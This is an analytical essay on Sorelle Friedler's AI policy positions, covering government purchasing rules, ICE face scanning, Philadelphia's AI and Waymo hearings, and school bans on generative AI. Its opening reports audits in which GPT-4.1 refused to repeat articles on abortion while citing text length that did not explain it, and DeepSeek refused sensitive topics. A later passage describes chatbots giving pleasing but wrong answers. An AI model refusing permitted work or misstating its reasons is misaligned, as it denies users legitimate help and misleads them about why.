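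That 20% was only two articles. When GPT-4.1's refusals on the subject rose a few days later, the researchers ran several prompts another 100 times each. The model refused to repeat an article on the history of abortion every time, but never refused an unrelated one about skilled workers. Texas legislators had just passed a bill against abortion medication, but the researchers could only speculate about a connection. Some refusals may have nothing to do with policy. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, though it repeated many longer articles without difficulty.

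### Should purchasing rules cover what AI says?

In 2023 Friedler, Haven and Chen looked forward to strict federal purchasing rules because they expected vendors to change their products to comply. The Action Plan also uses federal purchasing to influence vendors' products. This raises the question of why the government may refuse to buy software that nobody has tested for discrimination, but not a chatbot that it considers slanted.

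The administration has a reasonable case as a customer. An agency that uses a chatbot to draft letters or answer the public's questions has an interest in accurate, fair answers, and the company can still sell a different product to everyone else. The plan's supporters can also use Friedler's own research to argue that leaving the matter to companies isn't neutral either if filters wrongly block political speech and companies change them without telling anyone.

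In the same Brookings collection, Aaron Klein and Jude Poirier called the plan's goal of AI without ideological bias "laudable", but thought the plan ignored the decades of discrimination in the data that AI learns from. Nicol Turner Lee thought removing ideology from AI would be virtually impossible, because objective truth means different things to different people and developers' values affect how a model works.

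Brookings observed of the April memos that vendors rarely keep separate standards for public and private clients, which weakens the claim that companies can sell something different to non-government customers. Friedler, Haven and Chen were counting on the same tendency to spread rules about testing, but it would spread a rule about ideology just as well.

Friedler's piece doesn't explain how the objection fits with her support for testing requirements. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish conditions on how well a system works and whether its use respects people's rights from conditions on the views in its output.

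Suppose a benefits agency buys software that flags claims for fraud checks. The agency can require the vendor to report how often the software wrongly flags honest claimants of each race. Officials of either party can check those rates against the agency's records, and civil rights law already gives them a reason to ask for the rates. If the agency also buys a chatbot and requires it to be ideologically neutral about affirmative action, someone has to decide what the neutral answer is, and the next administration may decide differently.

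On this view, part of the "truth-seeking" requirement is unobjectionable. If the chatbot gives claimants the wrong filing deadline, the agency can insist that the vendor fix it, as with any other faulty product. The "ideologically neutral" requirement is harder because no agreed standard exists to write into a contract. Even on hate speech, where companies broadly share an aim, a separate study by Fasching and Lelkes found that seven AI systems judged the same kinds of statement differently, according to the Annenberg School for Communication.

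The distinction is not always clear. The red-teaming brief had argued that a fairness test depends on which idea of fairness the tester starts with, and the administration could call that choice ideological. A contract might also require that a filter wrongly block text about Muslims no more often than it wrongly blocks other text. That requirement would test for discrimination, but it would also make a company change what its system may say. Proebsting and colleagues accept that companies must set their own moderation norms, and ask for audits that show where those norms depart from widely shared ones. Requiring vendors to publish their error rates would be consistent with that position and with Friedler's, but dictating the rates would be much harder to reconcile with either.

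China is a more extreme case. Dai and colleagues note that its law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". In their audit, the Chinese model DeepSeek refused about 31% of articles on topics that are sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. A purchasing condition is far milder than such a law, and the audit can't show which refusals the law caused. But it does show how thoroughly a model can avoid a subject while still answering almost everything else, which is a reason to worry about any government that chooses those subjects.

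Governments may also influence companies without a formal rule. In February 2025, shortly after the change of administration, OpenAI announced that its moderation would give priority to "intellectual freedom". The paper does not show that the change of administration caused this decision, but a company that hopes for federal contracts has an obvious reason to consider the government's preferences. Friedler's principle would rule out the contract condition but would do little against informal pressure. Regular public audits would at least make changes in moderation visible.

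### Face recognition on the street

Friedler raised freedom of speech again in October 2025, this time about immigration enforcement, after 404 Media reported that agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) were scanning people's faces on the street to check their citizenship. In a social media post on 31 October, Friedler (2025) called this "a foundational threat to freedom of speech" and a poor use of the technology, writing that identifying people this way, with no recourse to other documents, "violates the ethics and scientific consensus of the field".

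The post is brief and doesn't explain the link to speech. The usual argument is that people who expect agents to identify them on sight may stay away from a protest. The complaint about documents is easier to check. According to an internal government document summarised in Slashdot's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, people cannot decline a scan by the app, Mobile Fortify, and the government stores the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. The ACLU of Maine quotes Congressman Bennie Thompson, who said ICE officials had described a match as "definitive" and had said an officer may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. Thompson was reporting a conversation, not a published rule.

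If Thompson's account is right, the practice is hard to defend on technical grounds. Face recognition is less accurate when people turn or tilt their heads, which is already a problem with photographs from border crossings. If an app wrongly identifies one person in 1,000 and agents scan 100,000 people, it will misidentify about 100 of them. A birth certificate could correct such a mistake, and the Blueprint's fifth protection calls for a person who can quickly do that.

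The administration's own policy supports this, since OMB's April 2025 memo lists biometric identification as an example of high-impact AI. Unless ICE had a waiver, one would therefore expect the app to need testing, an impact assessment and a meaningful opportunity for human intervention. However, the compliance deadline was still more than five months away when Friedler wrote the post.

Friedler also chairs the US Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. ACM's *Preeminent US Technology Policy Organization Announces New Leadership* (2023) describes the committee as a non-partisan group that advises legislators, the media and the public. Larry Medsker was chair from 2023 to 2025, according to ACM. In an ACM statement from before Friedler's term, the committee called for an immediate suspension of face recognition.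 Friedler's post expresses a similar view, but it is a personal comment, not a committee position.

Senator Ed Markey and several colleagues later introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act. Pressing Issues' *Ed Markey Wants ICE Out of Your Face* describes a bill that would ban both agencies from acquiring or using biometric surveillance, make them delete the data they already have, and let individuals and state officials sue. The bill would be much stronger than an OMB memo, which the agencies' own leaders apply and can waive. But lawmakers' bills and open letters on the subject had achieved little by June 2026, according to University of Michigan STPP (2026), a science and technology policy program.

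## 2025 and 2026: advice to cities and schools

Face recognition also came up at the Philadelphia City Council's first hearing on AI, on 15 October 2025, two weeks before Friedler's post about ICE. The council's technology committee held the hearing to find out how the city uses AI and how it protects residents, and Friedler was one of the outside experts who testified. Although a city has little say over what AI companies build, it decides what its own departments buy and use.

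### Philadelphia's first AI hearing

Friedler told the council that AI isn't magic. According to PhillyVoice's *City Council committee holds first hearing on artificial intelligence use in Philadelphia* (2025), she explained that chatbots learn from text across the internet, so they haven't necessarily been trained for the work a city needs. Developers also train them to give answers that people like, which may not be correct. "They're good at wordsmithing things to sound pleasing", Friedler said, but delivering city services is a different job.

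A resident who asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal a parking ticket may get a confident answer that is correct for Pittsburgh but not for her city, because the model learned from the rules of hundreds of cities. If 50,000 people ask one question each and the chatbot gets 98% right, 1,000 people will get a wrong answer. A better model would make fewer mistakes, and the city could supply its own rules for the model to use, but staff would still have to check a sample of answers to know whether that had worked.

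Friedler did not oppose all government use of AI, and gave the example of working through a backlog of cases faster at the Department of Veterans Affairs. She was more worried about widespread use. She compared AI to modernizing a factory, where automation replaces people's jobs, and said that data centers pollute the neighborhoods around them and had already raised electricity costs in Philadelphia. These harms come from the industry as a whole, and one city's chatbots add little to them, so they are a weaker guide to what Philadelphia should buy than the point about accuracy.

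Billy Penn (2025) reported that the experts urged the council to adopt strict guidelines that guarantee public accountability and oversight, and to ban or decommission harmful AI. These were the group's requests, so it would be a mistake to attribute each one to Friedler.

Melissa Scott, the city's chief information officer, and Kristin Bray, the mayor's chief legal counsel, spoke for the administration. Councilmember Rue Landau, who led the hearing, asked Scott to identify the city's AI experts. Scott replied that anyone in the world who claimed to be one "would be lying, because it's continuously transforming". Several witnesses, including Friedler, testified that they were AI experts, according to City & State's *Philly tech officials “failed” their first AI test*.

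Comparing error rates across groups works the same way on a new model as on an old one. A person who learns to do it will still be able to use that skill in three months, even though Scott was right that the products change quickly.

A more serious problem was that the officials didn't seem to know what the city was using. Scott listed several generative tools and said her office checks products for risks, including errors and bias, before agencies start using them. She said that, to her knowledge, the city did not use AI in public safety. Landau pointed out that it used facial recognition, gunshot detection and drones. After the hearing, the police department confirmed to Billy Penn that it used facial recognition in "limited, legally authorized investigations" and operated 125 cameras that read license plates. The impact assessments Friedler had recommended to states cannot begin until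 someone has a complete list of the systems in use.

Bray and Scott answered many other questions by pointing to future plans. Axios' *Philadelphia is launching an AI task force to guide city workers' use* (2025) reported that the administration would give employees some initial guidance within weeks and aimed to have an AI committee in place by late winter or early spring, with formal guidelines to follow by spring. Councilmember Mark Squilla lost patience and told the officials "We can't wait", according to KYW Newsradio's *City Council committee holds hearing on how the city uses artificial intelligence*.

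The policy came out on time, on 24 March 2026, according to the Philadelphia Office of Innovation and Technology's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Testimony* (2026). Every AI tool must now pass a security evaluation and a risk assessment, and receive governance committee approval and final clearance, before anyone uses it. In April, the City of Philadelphia's *My City, My News* (2026) told employees about new training on Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

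Campaigners disagree. *Freeze Spending On AI, Including AI-powered Drones and Surveillance Tech*, an undated petition written about six months after the hearing, says the city still has no policy on its use of AI and surveillance. Both accounts could be partly right, because a procedure for approving office software doesn't necessarily limit police drones, the petition's main target. In its testimony, the city promises "complete transparency" to the technology office, its security staff and the Law Department. It doesn't mention publishing assessments or telling residents when a tool affects them, both of which Friedler had wanted from state laws in 2023.

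### Driverless cars

Friedler testified to the council again on 12 May 2026, this time about driverless taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had been testing cars in Philadelphia since July 2025 and planned to start carrying passengers. Friedler said that self-driving cars make mistakes. She said they had stopped in the street because of puddles, driven the wrong way down a one-way street, and stopped on rail tracks with a train coming, according to KYW Newsradio's *City Council wants answers before driverless Waymo cars pick up passengers*.

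Waymo sent a written statement instead of a witness. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Activists and City Council want Waymo stopped in Philadelphia*, the statement cited studies of 170 million driverless miles in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer serious injury and fatal crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Friedler's examples don't contradict this figure, because three incidents are too few to show how often the cars fail. But crash statistics may not capture the problems she raised, since a car can block an ambulance without hitting anyone.

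PhillyVoice's *Waymo is a no-show at City Council hearing* (2026) reported that first responders in San Francisco and Austin had complained of cars blocking fire stations and ambulances. After Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, Austin's school district had asked the company to stop operating while buses picked up and dropped off children. Philadelphia could use a local record of such incidents, along with crash rates from other cities, to judge the service.

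Security is harder to judge from the testimony. One witness doubted that hacking the cars would take serious skill. 6abc's *Concerns over driverless cars in Philadelphia* (2026) attributed the remark to Friedler, but PhillyVoice attributed almost identical words to a Drexel University engineering professor, so it isn't safe to quote the remark as Friedler's. In PhillyVoice's version, the witness added that Waymo might have protections in place. Waymo says that independent audits have validated its safety record and its remote assistance program, which lets workers intervene from a distance. Council members would learn more from such an audit than from witnesses who don't know what protections the company has.

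The council can't require one because, under a 2022 state law, only Pennsylvania's transportation department, PennDOT, regulates driverless cars. Anna Kelly, a city transportation adviser, told the council that the city had no leverage even to ask Waymo for investment or other community benefits. Once PennDOT certifies the service, the company need only give the city ten days' notice before starting. "The fact of the matter is these things are driving on our streets", said Councilmember Jim Harrity, who chaired the hearing, according to WHYY's *Philadelphia officials question city’s lack of power over driverless cars* (2026).

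In one respect, this arrangement matches Friedler and her co-authors' 2023 recommendation to rely on an existing agency that knows its field and has clear authority. But the agency answers to the state, while Philadelphia's firefighters and police have to deal with stalled cars. The city also can't influence Waymo through procurement, because Waymo sells rides to passengers, not to the city. The council is therefore limited to persuasion and preparation, and Kelly's office was setting up a working group to discuss training for first responders.

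### The proposed ban in schools

Between the two hearings, Friedler made a more drastic proposal than any in her earlier work. *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI* (Friedler and Turner Lee, 2025) argued that schools should immediately stop students from using generative AI for essays, homework, study help, coding projects and other activities. The ban would last until researchers know how these tools affect learning and sufficient safeguards exist for children's wellbeing, privacy and opportunity to learn. The only exception would be classes about AI, such as a computer science course in which students build a system or a humanities class that examines its effects on society. The article switches between discussing schools and universities, so it isn't clear whether the ban would cover college students.

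They worry most that students will have AI do the work that teaches them to think. A student who writes a mediocre essay has still had to work out an argument, even if a chatbot could have written a better one. They also worry about inaccuracies, manipulation and hate speech in AI output, and they expect democratic backsliding to get worse if citizens can't think critically.

Friedler and Turner Lee want less wealthy students to have the same protection from misuse of AI as wealthy students. AI companies and funders often say that equity means giving working-class students access to AI. Friedler and Turner Lee respond that schools have long trained working-class children to be factory workers and upper-class children to be managers, and that wealthy Silicon Valley schools restricted phones long before others did.

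The evidence in the article is thin and comes mainly from Friedler's own teaching, in a third-year course on building modern AI systems. Some students who had relied on AI coding tools in their introductory courses stared at blank screens, unsure how to begin. Computer science teachers have started to call this the "junior-year wall". The account is believable, but it offers no comparison with students who learned without AI, and it can't show much about a ten-year-old learning fractions. The authors thought students struggled partly because the tools weren't advanced enough to do third-year assignments. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so a student may now get through the third year too without learning the basics.

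Friedler and Turner Lee concede that nobody yet knows whether every use of generative AI harms learning, but they think education is too important to wait for the answer.

They were also responding to a White House executive order that encourages technology companies to expand the use of AI in schools. They thought it had started a frenzy of companies trying to sell AI tutors and other teaching tools to school districts. They object to schools adopting these products before anyone knows their effect on learning. They don't want to keep AI off the curriculum, however, and they ask for training for teachers at every level, from pre-kindergarten to university.

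The order's influence is uncertain. *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy* (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas, 2026) discussed a survey of roughly the 25 largest districts, and Mills Rodrigo found it hard to tell what effect federal guidance had had. The large sums that AI companies had promised to invest in education were more visible.

The proposal departs from Friedler's 2023 position that companies and agencies should assess each system and disclose what they found. A school district following that advice would ask whether a math tutor works, and for which students, and could use it if the results were good. Under the ban, the district would have to keep even a good tutor out of the classroom until researchers reached some conclusion about generative AI in general. Friedler had suggested bans before, but on narrow practices, such as police use of software that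 claims to read emotions.

The ban also defines its scope by technology, whereas the Blueprint and the 2023 article defined theirs by impact. It would cover a chatbot that suggests a title for a poem but not an older program that decides which students get into advanced math, though the older program could affect students far more. Products also change after schools buy them. At a New York school board meeting in July 2026, someone answering for the school system couldn't say whether software bought without AI might gain it later, because the system didn't ask vendors.

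### The comparison with cellphones

The article's title relies on the success of phone bans, which the evidence still supports fairly well. *A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans* (Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff, 2026) summarises studies in which bans reduced phone use and raised achievement, though the gains varied by age and subject. Friedler and Turner Lee had made a similar claim about grades.

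The authors' own survey of a nationally representative sample of teenagers, conducted in October 2025 and again in May 2026, is less encouraging about enforcement. The share who ever used a phone during core classes rose from 28% to 42%, and 44% said their teachers had become less strict. The share rose from 25% to 35% where schools banned phones for the whole day, and from 32% to over 50% under looser rules. Strict bans do seem to last better, though these are teenagers' own reports and schools with strict rules may differ in other ways.

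A ban on generative AI would be harder to enforce than either kind of phone ban. A school can lock a phone in a pouch until the afternoon, but much of what Friedler and Turner Lee want to stop happens at home, where a student can open a chatbot on a family laptop. Schools could have students write more in class, which would keep them from using chatbots for those essays but leave less time for teaching.

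The two bans also remove different things. Phones mostly distract students from a lesson, so a school loses little by putting them away. A chatbot may do a student's work, but it may also explain a step that the teacher has no time to repeat. Schools restricted phones after research on their harms had accumulated, whereas Friedler and Turner Lee want schools to act before research has established AI's effects. They reply that it took years to recognise the risks of phones, and that children shouldn't have to go through that again. This is a good argument for caution with new products, but it doesn't show that the harms of AI will be similar.

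### The case for supervised use

Most of the large districts that Mills Rodrigo surveyed had chosen guardrails and lessons in AI literacy over a ban. Many let children up to about sixth grade use AI only while an adult monitors them, and let older students use approved tools on their own in class. The districts reasoned that students will encounter AI anyway, at home or at work, and should understand how it produces its answers.

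The best argument for this approach is what a good tool could do. Suppose a student adds ¾ and ⅙ by adding the tops and the bottoms, and gets 4/10. A general chatbot may simply supply 11/12, which the student copies. A tool set up for teaching could prompt the student to work out how many twelfths there are in ¾, then wait for an answer. The student still does the work that Friedler and Turner Lee want to protect, and the teacher can later see where the mistake was. This would help most in a class of thirty, and for children who have nobody at home to explain fractions.

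A ban that lasts until research shows whether AI supports learning would also make that research harder, because researchers need some students to use the tools and the article's only exception is for classes about AI. A limited trial with a comparison group, parental consent and published results would fit Friedler's earlier work on assessment better than a complete ban does.

Supervision has drawbacks too. In March 2026 New York City drafted a "stoplight" policy that put almost all student use in the yellow category and left decisions to individual teachers. Teachers complained that a child could go from a class that allowed chatbots to one that restricted them, and students wanted clear rules. A ban is at least easy to understand, and it spares teachers from working out which products are safe, which few have the time or information to do.

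### New York and Los Angeles

The country's two largest school districts announced AI moratoriums on 2 September 2026. New York City banned student-facing AI from kindergarten to eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year, while high school students may use a limited set of approved tools. Los Angeles suspended generative AI on district devices for all of its estimated 378,000 students for one year, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

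Both policies are narrower than what Friedler and Turner Lee proposed. New York's policy exempts high school students from the full ban, allows AI pilots in some schools and puts few limits on staff. The Los Angeles moratorium covers every grade but applies to district devices, so students can still use chatbots on a phone or computer at home. Mills Rodrigo describes pressure from coalitions of parents, teachers and students in both cities. There is no evidence that the article influenced either decision.

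Both districts have reversed themselves before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it on school devices and networks a month later. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules.

This time each district has a year to write a longer-term policy. New York's pilots could supply some of the evidence that Friedler and Turner Lee wanted schools to wait for. The AI Moratorium Coalition, which had campaigned for a complete two-year pause there, objects to the pilots and complains that the city has no metrics for evaluating the tools. Without them, the city could end the year knowing little more about how AI affects learning.
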